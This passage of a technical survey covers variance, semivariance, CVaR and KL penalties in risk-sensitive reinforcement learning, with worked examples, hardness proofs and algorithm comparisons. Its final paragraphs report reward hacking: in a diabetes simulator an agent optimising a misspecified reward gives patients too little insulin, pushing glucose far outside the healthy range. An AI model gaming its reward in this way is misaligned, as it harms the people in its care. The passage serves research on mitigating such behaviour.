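A penalty leads to the same behaviour. Always taking the further reward gives a total of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, so it scores 1.5 − 0.25c. Declining it after a win scores 1, which is better if c is above 2. This threshold is half that of the earlier coin toss because all the rewards are doubled. An agent that recalculated after winning the toss would take the further reward of 1, because that reward would then be certain.

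Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, prove that this example reflects a general result about undiscounted processes with non-negative rewards that run until they reach a goal state. For any penalty weight, there is a level of accumulated reward beyond which every optimal policy minimises the expected reward still to come.

The accumulated reward at which the agent starts to decline more can be surprisingly low. In one of their examples, the agent accumulates 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on, and then decides whether to accept one more unit. An agent that always accepts has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so its score at c = 1, which is the mean minus the variance, is 0. The best policy that accepts only below a cut-off accepts with 0 or 1 and declines with 2 or more, so it turns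 down the extra unit in the quarter of runs with the highest accumulated reward. Its mean is 1.75, its variance is about 1.19, and its score is 0.56.

A penalty on the per-step variance is milder in this respect. It depends only on the occupancy measure d, which leaves out the reward collected so far, so the agent has no reason to keep track of that reward. But the penalty still counts gains as risk. If the sure 0.5 and the coin toss are the two actions in a single state and γ = 0.9, always choosing the toss gives J = 7.5 and a per-step variance of 0.0625. Always choosing the sure 0.5 gives J = 5 and zero variance, so the agent prefers it once c exceeds 40.

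### When variance is a reasonable choice

*Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) defends variance on practical grounds. People seem to understand it well, and mutual funds report the Sharpe ratio every year. The main alternative at the time, exponential utility, has a coefficient that few people could choose by intuition.

Penalising variance also has a mathematical justification when returns are normally distributed, because the mean and variance then determine the whole distribution, including the probability of any shortfall. Among policies with the same mean, the one with the smallest variance is the least likely to fall below any given level under that mean. Piribauer and colleagues add that for normal returns, maximising an exponential utility with coefficient α is the same as penalising variance with c = α/2. A return is often close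 to normal when it adds up many nearly independent rewards, as in the safe-or-risky example, but not when it depends on one rare event.

An unusually high total is sometimes a fault. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a manufacturing process that deposits material on a surface, where the aim is to deposit a lot while keeping all the components alike. An extra-thick coating is then a defect, so an agent is right to slow down after a fast start.

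Where high totals are welcome, c can be kept small enough that an option with a higher return in every case also scores higher, but such a small weight may not achieve much. The ordering is guaranteed as long as no return is more than 1/(2c) above the mean. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the return can never exceed its mean by more than 10, so any c up to 0.05 is safe. In the safe-or-risky example, however, an agent that penalises return variance prefers always-safe to always-risky only when c is above 2/1.1, or about 1.8. At that weight 1/(2c) is 0.28, and about 40% of always-risky runs end more than 0.28 above the mean, so extra reward in those runs would lower the score.

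### Semivariance and conditional value at risk

An obvious repair is to count only the deviations below the mean. This is the semivariance, which Markowitz himself introduced into portfolio choice:

semivariance = E[min(G − J, 0)²].

In the choice between a sure 0.5 and a toss for 0.5 or 1, the semivariance of the toss is 0.03125, half its variance. An agent penalized for semivariance therefore rejects the toss when c exceeds 8, instead of 4 with the variance penalty. It can still reject a toss that never pays less than the sure option, because a larger prize raises the mean and so puts the unchanged payoff of 0.5 further below it.

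Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, found the same effect in decision processes. For every penalty weight, they construct a process in which an agent that penalises semivariance must minimise its future reward after a good start. If the agent instead penalises the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, with a weight of at most 1/2, there is always an optimal policy that goes back to maximising reward once it has collected enough. With a weight above 1/2, such a policy may not exist.

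Measuring shortfalls from a fixed target instead of from the mean works at any penalty weight. With a target of 0.5, neither option in the coin-toss example ever falls short, so the agent takes the toss whatever the value of c. Baier and colleagues prove that under such a penalty, optimal policies maximise reward once they have accumulated enough. *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (2026) describes both the mean-based and target-based versions for investors, and notes that the target-based one remains a convex problem even if the target is itself random, such as a market index. However, somebody has to choose the target, and a designer who can say what total the agent needs has already decided much of what reliability means.

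Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst runs, so using it means choosing what percentage of runs to average instead of a target. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) calls it the best-known "coherent" risk measure, a class whose defining properties include monotonicity. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore never ranks the toss below the sure 0.5, though it may be indifferent between them because the worst half of the tosses all pay 0.5.

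Which policy has the higher CVaR can depend on the percentage of worst runs being averaged. In the safe-or-risky example, the worst 5% of always-risky runs earn about 4.7 on average, less than the 5 that always-safe guarantees, but the worst 20% earn about 5.5. Su notes that for discounted returns, the best policy under CVaR depends on the history, or on an extra continuous variable added to the state.

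Tangri and Calliess show that any policy that meets a shortfall limit according to Cantelli's inequality also meets the corresponding CVaR limit, and that any policy that meets the CVaR limit also keeps the shortfall probability within bounds. Suppose the agent must earn at least 5 in 95% of runs. Always-risky meets this requirement because it falls short in only about 3.5% of runs. But it fails the CVaR test because its worst 5% of runs average less than 5, and it fails Cantelli's test because the inequality gives an upper bound of 22% on its shortfall probability, well above the 5% allowed.

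### Why the penalised optimum is all or nothing

With a penalty on the per-step variance, some deterministic policy is always optimal. This variance is the mean squared reward minus the square of the mean reward. Both means are linear in d, and the square of a linear function is convex, so the variance is concave in d. The penalised objective, J minus c times the variance, is therefore convex in d because J is linear. Any occupancy measure is a weighted average of corners of the polytope, so by convexity its score is at most the same weighted average of the corners' scores, and hence at most the score of the best corner. As with the risk-neutral objective, that corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

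Altman and Shwartz write the variance-penalised long-run reward in the same way, as a linear term plus the square of a linear term. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance* (2020) also finds that a deterministic policy can be optimal for its combined objective.

Penalties on the return variance give a similar result. Piribauer and colleagues consider an agent that follows one policy with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. The variance of its total is

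pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂ + p(1 − p)(J₁ − J₂)²,

where V₁, V₂, J₁ and J₂ are the variances and means under the two policies. The last term is never negative, so mixing adds variance and brings no gain in the mean to make up for it. In their undiscounted setting they conclude that some deterministic policy is optimal, although it may have to remember the reward collected so far. The semivariance does not behave this way. Baier and colleagues give the example of a sure 40 against an even chance of 0 or 100, where at c = 0.01 it is best to gamble with probability 0.21.

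In the safe-or-risky example, where the agent gambles with probability q and the per-step variance is 0.25q − 0.04q², the penalised objective is

5 + 2q − c(0.25q − 0.04q²).

At q = 0 this is 5, and at q = 1 it is 7 − 0.21c, so the two are equal at c = 2/0.21, or about 9.5. At that weight, q = 0.5 gives 4.90, less than the 5 at either extreme. As c increases past 9.5, the best policy jumps from gambling on every step to never gambling, and J drops from 7 to 5. No value of c makes an intermediate q optimal, whereas under a KL penalty the policy changes gradually.

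Near the jump, small errors in the model can reverse the policy. Suppose the designer sets c = 9.5 and estimates the risky action's success probability from data. If the estimate is 0.69, the policy switches at a c of about 8.9 and the agent never takes the risky action, but if the estimate is 0.71, the switch comes at about 10.2 and the agent always takes it.

### A cap in place of a penalty

Suppose the designer instead maximises J subject to a per-step variance of at most 0.1. Solving 0.25q − 0.04q² = 0.1 gives q ≈ 0.43, so the agent takes the risky action on about 43% of its steps and earns 5.86. Of the two deterministic policies, always-risky exceeds the cap with a variance of 0.21, and always-safe earns only 5. A cap cuts through the polytope, so the best remaining point may lie on the cut rather than at an original corner.

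Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a one-step example to prove that randomising can raise the mean reward when the variance of the total reward is capped. One action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. If the cap is 0.5, a deterministic agent has to take the first action and gets a reward of 0. If the agent instead takes the second action with probability p, its reward has mean p and variance 2p − p², which stays within the cap up to p ≈ 0.29.

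This is consistent with the result about penalties. Mixing still adds variance, as the formula of Piribauer and colleagues shows. But the cap allows some variance, which lets the mixed policy reach a higher expected reward. The penalty applies to every unit of variance, and under it one of the pure policies always does at least as well as the mixed one.

A designer therefore can't always find the capped solution by trying different values of c. In the safe-or-risky example, the penalised objective is flat at q = 0.43 when c is about 9.3, but that point is a local minimum, so an algorithm that climbs the objective would move away from it.

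Tamar and colleagues instead penalize only variance above the cap, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. As the penalty's weight increases, the best policy approaches the capped solution. With a cap of 0.1 and a weight of 1,000, the optimum in the example is q ≈ 0.45, close to the 0.43 that the cap allows.

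## Why variance is hard to optimise and which methods are used

The examples so far had few enough policies to compare by hand. A process with 20 states and two actions per state has about a million deterministic policies, and far more if the agent's actions can also depend on the reward it has collected. Richard Bellman's recursion finds the policy with the highest expected return without listing them all, but it does not work for variance.

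### Why Bellman's recursion fails

Bellman's method, dynamic programming, works from later decisions back to earlier ones. If v*(s) is the best expected return from state s, then

v*(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v*(s′)].

An algorithm that maximises expected return can therefore choose the action in each state separately, given only the values of the next states. This relies on monotonicity: if one continuation has at least as high an expected return as another from every state, it still does after any shared first step. Variance isn't monotone in this sense, so the recursion from earlier in the report can compute the variance of a fixed policy but doesn't help to choose one.

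Sobel proves this with a two-state example in which γ = 0.5. State 2 gives a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 2. State 1 gives no reward and offers three actions: stay, move to state 2, or gamble, which leads to state 2 with probability α and otherwise back to state 1. One continuation, "leave", always moves from state 1 to state 2, while another, "stay", always remains in state 1. Both are deterministic, so both have zero variance from either state.

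The two continuations have equal variance on their own, but not when the same gamble precedes each. If "leave" follows the gamble, the continuation is worth 2 or 1, which becomes 1 or 0.5 after discounting, so the variance is α(1 − α)/4. If "stay" follows, the continuation is worth 2 or 0, which becomes 1 or 0, so the variance is α(1 − α), four times as large.

This example turns a tie into a ranking, but a small change to it reverses a ranking. Let the move from state 1 to state 2 give a reward of +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. From state 1, "leave" now has a variance of 0.04 and "stay" still has none, so "stay" ranks as the safer continuation. After a gamble with α = 0.5, the variance is 0.0675 with "leave" and 0.25 with "stay". This happens because the first step's contribution to the variance depends on how far apart the continuation's means are, and a ranking by variance ignores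 those means.

### Plans that do not survive reconsideration

The same defect makes variance penalties time-inconsistent, so a plan that is optimal at the start may stop being optimal midway. In the earlier two-stage coin-toss example, the best plan at c = 4 has a score of 1 and is to accept the toss, then decline the further reward after a win.

An agent gets the full benefit of the plan only if it commits to it. An agent that recalculates after the toss always takes the further reward, which lowers its score, judged from the start, to 0.5. At c = 8 that score is −0.5, so an agent that foresees its recalculation does better to quit before the toss with a score of 0.

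*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) describes an approach by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz that restores Bellman's principle by redefining the state as a probability distribution over the original states. The new problem is time-consistent, but its state space is continuous and high-dimensional, which makes the problem computationally intractable.

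### The hardness theorem

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove a hardness result that applies to every method, not just the one these failures rule out. They show that, for processes with a fixed number of steps, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a policy whose total reward has a mean of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description.

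Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is known to be NP-hard. Given positive integers r₁, …, rₙ, can one split them into two groups with equal sums? They turn any such list into a decision process:

1. The agent starts in a state with one action and no reward. With probability 1/2 the run ends there, with a total of 0.
2. Otherwise the agent passes through n states in order. In state i it chooses between a reward of +rᵢ and a reward of −rᵢ.

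Half of all runs end with a total reward of 0 whatever the agent does. The variance is therefore zero only if the other runs also total 0, which requires the positive and negative choices to cancel. So a zero-variance policy exists if and only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

With the list 3, 5, 8, 10, the agent can choose +3, −5, −8 and +10 and get 0 every time, because 3 + 10 = 5 + 8. The list 3, 5, 8, 12 can't be split into two groups with equal sums. The closest split leaves a difference of 2, so the smallest possible variance is 1. Four numbers have only 16 combinations of signs to check, but 60 numbers have about 10¹⁸. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether the variance can be zero would also solve all these puzzles quickly.

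The problem is hard even though the process has only one chance event, at the start. Replacing the limit on variance with a penalty doesn't make it easier. At c = 3, the best penalised score in this process is 0 if the numbers split evenly and negative if they don't, so computing the best score is just as hard.

### What the agent can observe

The subset-sum argument holds whether or not the agent can see its past rewards, and whether or not it can randomise. For agents that see only the current state and the time, Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove the stronger result that the problem is *strongly* NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small. Subset-sum is not hard in this sense, because for small integers one can solve it by keeping a table of the reachable totals.

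The second proof uses 3SAT, the standard logic problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause is a statement such as "x₂ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₅ is true". In the corresponding process, a run either ends immediately with no reward or begins at a randomly chosen clause. The agent picks one of the clause's three parts and gets +1 if that part holds when its variable is true, or −1 if it holds when its variable is false. The agent then moves to a state for that variable, where it chooses a final reward of +1 or −1.

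The variance is zero only if the final reward always cancels the first. An agent that remembers its first reward can easily do this, but one that sees only the variable's state must make a choice that works for every clause it might have come from. Choosing −1 amounts to setting the variable to true, and choosing +1 to setting it to false. The agent can therefore achieve zero variance only if some setting of the variables satisfies all the clauses. This holds even though no reward is larger than 1.

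Knowing the accumulated reward therefore makes the problem easier and improves the best achievable result. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this in their algorithms. If the rewards are integers of size at most K and there are T steps, the accumulated reward has at most 2KT + 1 possible values, so adding it to the state gives a larger but still manageable process. The expected total and expected squared total are both linear in the probabilities of the final augmented states, so a linear programme can determine whether any policy has a given mean and at most a given variance.

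The running time is pseudopolynomial, meaning it grows polynomially with the value of K rather than with the number of digits in K.

The original problem, which requires a mean of *at least* some level, is harder because the achievable pairs of mean and variance need not form a convex set. In a simple example from Tamar and colleagues, an agent makes two choices in a row, each worth +1 or −1. It can get a total reward of −2, 0 or 2 with no variance, but it can reach a mean of 1 only by randomising, which adds variance.

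Mannor and Tsitsiklis avoid this difficulty by dividing the range of possible means into short intervals and solving one linear programme for each. This approximates the whole trade-off curve, with a small error in both the mean and the variance, in time polynomial in K, the size of the process and the inverses of the two errors. If rewards are not integers, they first round them down to a fine grid. The method finds the global optimum to within the chosen errors, but it requires a known model and a manageable table of accumulated rewards. They left open whether a pseudopolynomial algorithm can compute the curve exactly.

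### Policy gradients on the return variance

In most applications the model is unknown or too large for such tables. Tamar and colleagues give up on global optimality and improve a policy in small steps. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. After each episode (a run that ends), the learner computes

z = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

the direction in which to change θ to make that episode more likely. Writing G for the episode's total reward, the gradient of the mean is E[Gz], so θ moves further towards episodes that earned more. The gradient of the variance is

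∇Var(G) = E[G²z] − 2J∇J.

The last term causes trouble because it multiplies two expectations. An estimate of the product from a single episode is biased, since the same luck enters both factors. One could use two independent sets of episodes, which researchers call double sampling. Tamar and colleagues keep running estimates of the mean and variance instead, Ĵ and V̂, and update them after every episode with step size α:

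Ĵ ← Ĵ + α(G − Ĵ)

V̂ ← V̂ + α(G² − Ĵ² − V̂)

The policy then changes with a smaller step size β:

θ ← θ + β[G − 2k max(0, V̂ − b)(G² − 2ĴG)]z,

where b is the cap on variance and k is the weight on exceeding it. (The update printed in the paper leaves out the last G, which its own gradient formula requires.) The ratio β/α shrinks towards zero, so the policy eventually changes so slowly that the estimates keep up with it. Under standard conditions on the step sizes and the smoothness of the objective, they prove that θ converges to a local optimum of the penalised objective.

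They tested the method on a simulated portfolio. An investor holds cash at a fixed interest rate and can put a fixed fraction of it into an asset that can't be sold before maturity and may default. Maximising the mean gave a risky policy with higher gains, while capping the variance at 20 gave a more cautious one. Maximising the Sharpe ratio gave a policy that almost never bought the risky asset, which surprised them enough to suggest that other risk measures might be wiser. They plot the distributions of outcomes for one simple market, so the experiment shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how well.

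Even in the safe-or-risky example, always-safe and always-risky are both local optima when the agent penalises return variance with c between about 1.5 and 2.2. Gradient ascent ends at one or the other depending on where it starts.

### Replacing the mean with a guess

Later methods rely on a simple identity. If R has mean m, then for any number y,

E[(R − y)²] = Var(R) + (m − y)².

Measuring deviations from a guess y instead of the true mean overstates the variance by the squared error of the guess. If y is held fixed, the penalty is an ordinary expected value, so standard methods apply.

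Bisi and colleagues apply this to the per-step reward variance. They maximise m − λ × per-step variance, where λ is c(1 − γ) in the notation used here. For a fixed policy, this is the expected value of the modified reward

R − λ(R − m)²,

so both the variance and its gradient follow from a linear Bellman equation. The difficulty is that m changes with the policy. Suppose that a new policy with mean m′ is scored using the old m. By the identity, its true objective equals that score plus λ(m′ − m)². The score can therefore only understate the new policy, and any improvement in the score is a real one.

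Their algorithm, trust region volatility optimisation (TRVO), combines this with an existing method for safe policy updates. Data from the old policy predict a new policy's performance well only if the two behave alike. TRVO therefore subtracts

(2εγ/(1 − γ)) × the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state

from the predicted score, where ε bounds the predicted gain from changing the action in a single state. Maximising what remains gives an update that cannot make the objective worse. The KL divergence here limits the size of each update. Its reference point moves along with the policy, so it doesn't hold the agent near a fixed prior.

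The guarantee applies to exact updates, and the practical version uses approximations. Even exact updates need not reach the global optimum.

Bisi and colleagues tested TRVO on trading the S&P 500 index, using daily prices from the 1980s to 2019. Each episode lasted 50 days. The agent saw the last ten daily price changes, could buy, sell or stay out, and paid a fee whenever it changed position. Over a range of penalty weights, TRVO gave a better trade-off between mean return and per-step variance than an algorithm that applied an exponential utility to each reward. It also did better than their plain policy gradient, which had not converged after the same number of iterations.

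### Mean-variance policy iteration

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson use the identity in a different form. The variance contains the squared mean, and

m² = max over y of (2my − y²),

with the maximum at y = m. Maximising the penalised objective over policies is therefore the same as maximising over policies and y together. Their mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI) alternates between two steps:

1. Set y to the mean reward per step of the current policy.
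2. Find the policy that maximises the expected return for the reward R − λR² + 2λyR.

The second step treats y as a fixed number, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can carry it out. Neither step can lower the objective. For policies with adjustable parameters, the objective provably converges and its gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero along the way, which guarantees a stationary point but not a global optimum.

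The safe-or-risky example shows the difference when c = 9 and γ = 0.9, which give λ = 0.9. Always-risky is the better policy, with a score of 5.11 against 5 for always-safe. If MVPI starts from always-safe, it sets y = 0.5. The modified reward R − 0.9(R − 0.5)², which differs from MVPI's only by a constant, is then 0.5 for safe and averages 0.475 for risky, so MVPI keeps the safe policy and stops. If it starts from always-risky, it sets y = 0.7. The averages are then 0.464 for safe and 0.511 for risky, so it keeps the risky policy. For any c between 8 and about 11.8, MVPI's result depends on the starting policy.

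In a small known model, an easy remedy is to try many values of y and solve the ordinary decision problem that each one gives. If y differs from the best policy's mean by e, the resulting policy's score is at most ce² below the optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1 and c = 9, a grid of 101 values gets within 0.0003 of the global optimum. The per-step variance is thus much easier to optimise than the return variance, to which the hardness theorem applies.

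For large problems, Zhang, Liu and Whiteson combined MVPI with TD3, a standard risk-neutral algorithm for continuous actions. They tested it on eight robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action. They trained each method for a million steps in each of ten runs with λ = 1, then measured the return over 100 further episodes. The table gives the changes relative to plain TD3.

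| Task | Mean return | Return variance | Mean minus variance | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% | +42% | +32% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% | +99% | +285% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% | +88% | +30% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | +4% | +42% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | +72% | +81% |
| Reacher | −1% | 0% | −1% | −1% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% | +96% | +130% |

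The method penalised only the per-step variance, but the return variance fell on six tasks, so the per-step variance worked as a proxy here. The loss in mean return differed greatly between tasks. Hopper lost 3% of its mean return for a 71% cut in variance, whereas Walker2d and Ant lost more than half of theirs. The combined score barely reflects these losses because the variances are so large that the mean hardly affects it. On most tasks, the score improves by almost exactly the percentage by which the variance falls.

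By the same score, MVPI beat a version of TRVO on seven of the eight tasks. The methods that penalise return variance directly, including Tamar and colleagues' method, learned almost nothing on any robot, with one exception on Reacher. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson suspect the cause is the G² term, which makes gradient estimates very noisy.

### A finite-horizon algorithm for the return variance

Xia and Yu bring the guess back to the variance of the total reward, for known processes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They choose a guess y for the mean total and maximise the expectation of

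G − c(G − y)².

The squared term depends on the whole run, so the algorithm includes the amount still needed to reach y in the state. This amount starts at y and falls by each reward the agent receives. If an amount u is left at the end, the agent receives a final penalty of cu². Every term in the objective is now additive, so dynamic programming can find the best policy for that y. The algorithm then resets y to this policy's mean accumulated reward and repeats.

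For processes with finitely many states and actions, the best score as a function of y consists of finitely many concave quadratic pieces, one for each policy that is best over some range of y, so it can have several peaks. Xia and Yu prove that their algorithm stops at a local optimum after finitely many rounds. It reaches the global optimum if the states and actions form convex sets and both the rewards and the transitions are linear in them.

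The coin toss at c = 4 has three such peaks. If the first guess is below 0.375, the algorithm settles on quitting, sets y = 0 and stays there, scoring 0. If the guess is above 1.375, it settles on always taking the further reward, which scores 0.5. Only a guess in between leads to the best plan, which scores 1. Xia and Yu reject trying every possible y because it takes too much computation, but a grid of guesses would again come close to the global optimum, provided the table of accumulated rewards is small enough to fill in. In general, the table can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the hardness theorem still applies.

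Investing satisfies the linearity condition. The algorithm was tested on a known four-period problem with three risky assets and a riskless one that returns 4% per period. It reached the correct mean final wealth of about 10.1 from every starting guess (2, 5, 10, 12 and 20). It also reportedly found the global optimum in a queueing problem, but only local optima in an inventory problem.

The investing example also shows how hard c is to interpret. The investor starts with a wealth of 1. Under the example's formula for the best policy with c = 2, the investor begins by borrowing about 25 times this wealth to buy risky assets, even though that value of c may sound cautious.

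The timed variance that Cacciamani and colleagues proposed in 2026 would fit the same scheme, with a separate guess for the mean reward at each time step. Fixing these guesses turns it, too, into an ordinary expected cost.

### Sensitivity to scale and the Gini deviation

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, argue that both variances make learning fragile. They object that the gradient of the return variance contains the squared return, G², which can dominate the other terms when rewards are large. Scaling down all the rewards first doesn't solve this, because it also changes the balance between mean and variance.

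They object that the per-step variance counts a large but certain reward as a risk. Their example is a maze on a six-by-six grid, where each move gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives a fixed positive reward. The shortest route crosses a square whose reward is −15, −1 or 13, with an average of −1. A slightly longer route avoids that square. Every run along the longer route earns the same total, so its return variance is zero. But the variance of the rewards along it is 10 when the goal reward is 10, and 36.4 when the goal reward is 20.

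This can stop an agent from learning to reach the goal. With λ = 0.2 and a policy that wanders at random, MVPI's modified reward turns a goal reward of 20 into about −61. Wandering until the 100-step limit gives a total reward of about −95, so the agent still heads for the goal. A goal reward of 40 becomes about −281, which is worse than wandering, so the agent avoids the goal. In experiments, MVPI found the safe route when the goal was worth 20 but failed when it was worth 40.

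The objective is at fault, because even a perfect optimiser would wander. With a goal worth 40 and the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, m − 0.2 × per-step variance is about −0.29 for the safe route and −0.11 for wandering. The three methods based on return variance also did worse with the larger goal reward, although the safe route's return variance was still zero. Their objective still favoured a sensible policy, but their gradient estimates were poor.

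Luo and colleagues propose penalising the Gini deviation instead. It is half the expected absolute difference between the returns of two independent runs:

D(G) = ½ E|G₁ − G₂|.

Unlike variance, it does not square the difference, so multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both the mean and the penalty by ten, and the best policy stays the same. The Gini deviation is at most the standard deviation divided by √3. (The paper states this bound with the variance in place of the standard deviation, which cannot hold at every scale.)

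It has another advantage, which follows from the fact that the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half their difference:

J − D(G) = E[min(G₁, G₂)].

With a weight of 1, the agent therefore maximises the expected result of the worse of two runs. Raising the reward in any outcome can't lower this value, so for weights up to 1 the agent never prefers an option that gives less reward in every case. Variance penalties don't guarantee this at any fixed weight. In the maze, however, Luo and colleagues used a weight of 1.2, which is slightly above the limit for this guarantee.

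The method estimates the gradient from a batch of episodes sorted by return. It weights each episode according to its rank and the gaps between the returns, without using squared terms. Like the other gradient methods, it moves towards a local optimum.

In one of the harder tests, a lunar-landing game, landing on the right half of the ground added a random reward with mean zero and a standard deviation of 90. The three return-variance methods did not learn a reasonable policy, and MVPI avoided landing because its modified reward discouraged successful landings. The Gini method earned about as much as a risk-neutral learner and landed on the noise-free left side more often.

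The results on three simulated robots were less one-sided. The Gini method earned more than the return-variance methods and spent less time in the noisy region, but MVPI also learned to avoid that region on all three. When Luo and colleagues made the noise fade with distance, so that a robot had to keep moving forward to escape it, only the Gini method clearly did so. The Gini method needs many episodes per update (50 in the maze and 30 in the landing game), whereas MVPI with TD3 updates after every step.

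## KL divergence from a prior policy and the policies it selects

A prior policy π₀ can carry information that the recorded rewards lack, such as the equipment damage in the first section's example. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) mentions expert demonstrations, a safe earlier policy, and a controller that keeps a machine stable as possible sources of the prior.

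The prior can also come from another program. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) trains policies for simulated robots with a planner as the prior. The planner simulates many action sequences before each move, which takes a lot of computation. A weighted KL penalty discourages the learned policy from departing from the planner's choices. A weight of zero removes this penalty, while a very large weight makes the policy copy the planner. Intermediate weights led to faster learning and better final performance than either extreme.

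### Definition and a small case

The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution p₀ is

KL(p‖p₀) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)),

where log is the natural logarithm. This is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over outcomes drawn from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are equal.

Suppose the prior in the safe-or-risky example gambles on 10% of its steps and a new policy gambles on half. Then

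KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511.

This number measures the average evidence each action gives about which policy is in control. If an observer watches the new policy act and initially considers it and the prior equally likely, each action adds 0.511 on average to the log-odds of the new policy. After ten actions the log-odds average 5.11, which corresponds to odds of about 165 to 1.

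### Actions, runs and occupancy measures

A KL penalty can compare the two policies' action probabilities in each state, their distributions over whole runs, or their occupancy measures.

For action probabilities, one computes the KL divergence in each state and averages it over the time that the new policy spends there:

expected action KL = Σₛ d(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π₀(·|s)),

where d(s) is the sum of d(s,a) over the actions.

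The probability of a whole run is a product of starting, action and transition probabilities. If both policies act in the same process, the starting and transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, and only the action probabilities remain. For runs of fixed length, the trajectory KL is therefore the sum of the expected action KLs at each step, as *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) notes. To include discounting, suppose that a run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. Step t then takes place with probability γᵗ, so

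trajectory KL = Σₜ γᵗ E[KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π₀(·|sₜ))] = expected action KL / (1 − γ).

Zhang and colleagues penalise the KL divergence between occupancy measures, KL(d‖d₀). Because d(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s), its log-ratio splits into two parts:

log(d(s,a)/d₀(s,a)) = log(d(s)/d₀(s)) + log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)).

Averaging both sides under d gives the chain rule:

occupancy KL = state KL + expected action KL.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest penalising only the state KL when demonstrations record the states the demonstrator visited but not the actions they took. In the safe-or-risky example, this penalty is always zero because there is only one state, so it can't distinguish a safe policy from a risky one.

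### How the three forms bound each other

The state KL is never negative, so the occupancy KL is at least the expected action KL. For an upper bound, consider the last state-action pair before the run stops. Its distribution is exactly the occupancy measure, because the stopping time has the geometric distribution described in the first section. An observer who sees only this pair has less information than one who sees the whole run, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. The occupancy KL is therefore at most the trajectory KL, which gives

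expected action KL ≤ occupancy KL ≤ expected action KL / (1 − γ).

*Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) instead proves the upper bound from the flow constraints. A fraction 1 − γ of each policy's state distribution is the initial state distribution, which is the same for both policies. The rest is the policy's occupancy measure passed through the same transitions. The KL divergence between the state distributions is therefore at most γ times the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, and substituting this into the chain rule gives the bound.

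The occupancy KL equals the lower bound when both policies spend the same share of time in each state, as in the earlier process with a good state and a bad state. If the prior moves at random, always staying and always switching both have an occupancy KL of log 2, or about 0.69. They also have the same J of 5, so an agent with this penalty is indifferent between them, although their return variances are 25 and 0.07. The KL formula does not include rewards, so it does not show whether a departure from the prior raises or lowers the variance of the return.

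The occupancy KL equals the upper bound when the last state-action pair determines the whole run. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves this for deterministic processes in which only one sequence of actions leads to each state. A language model that generates text token by token meets this condition if its state is the text so far. In such processes, the action and occupancy penalties differ only by a constant factor, so adjusting the weight c can make them equal.

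The upper bound requires both policies to have the same start-state distribution and transitions. Demonstrators who worked in a slightly different environment may have an occupancy measure that no policy can reproduce in the agent's environment. The occupancy KL then stays above zero whichever policy the agent follows.

### Small changes in actions that lead to different states

Suppose a machine starts in working order and γ is 0.99. At each step the agent can be careful or careless, and one careless step breaks the machine for good. The prior is careless with probability 0.1% at each step, and the new policy with probability 1%. The machine works for a discounted share of time

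(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of carelessness. This is 91% under the prior but only 50% under the new policy.

| Measure of the departure | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Expected action KL | 0.007 |
| State KL | 0.552 |
| Occupancy KL | 0.559 |
| Trajectory KL | 0.707 |

The occupancy KL is about 79 times the expected action KL. With the same weight c, an action-level penalty would therefore be very small for a change that leaves the machine broken half the time.

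Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction, in which the probability of leaving a state rises from 1 − γ to 2(1 − γ). As γ goes to 1, the difference in action probabilities approaches zero, but the time spent in that state still falls by about a third.

They also found the effect in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The agent's reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the prior received a higher reward. Its actions stayed close to the prior's, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. On a separate reward for the patients' health, the prior scored −72.6 (in thousands). With the best weight for each penalty, the median score was −73.4 for an action-level KL penalty and −48.9 for an occupancy penalty. However, in two of the four grid worlds tested in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for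 Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), no weight on the occupancy KL ranked the desired policy first.

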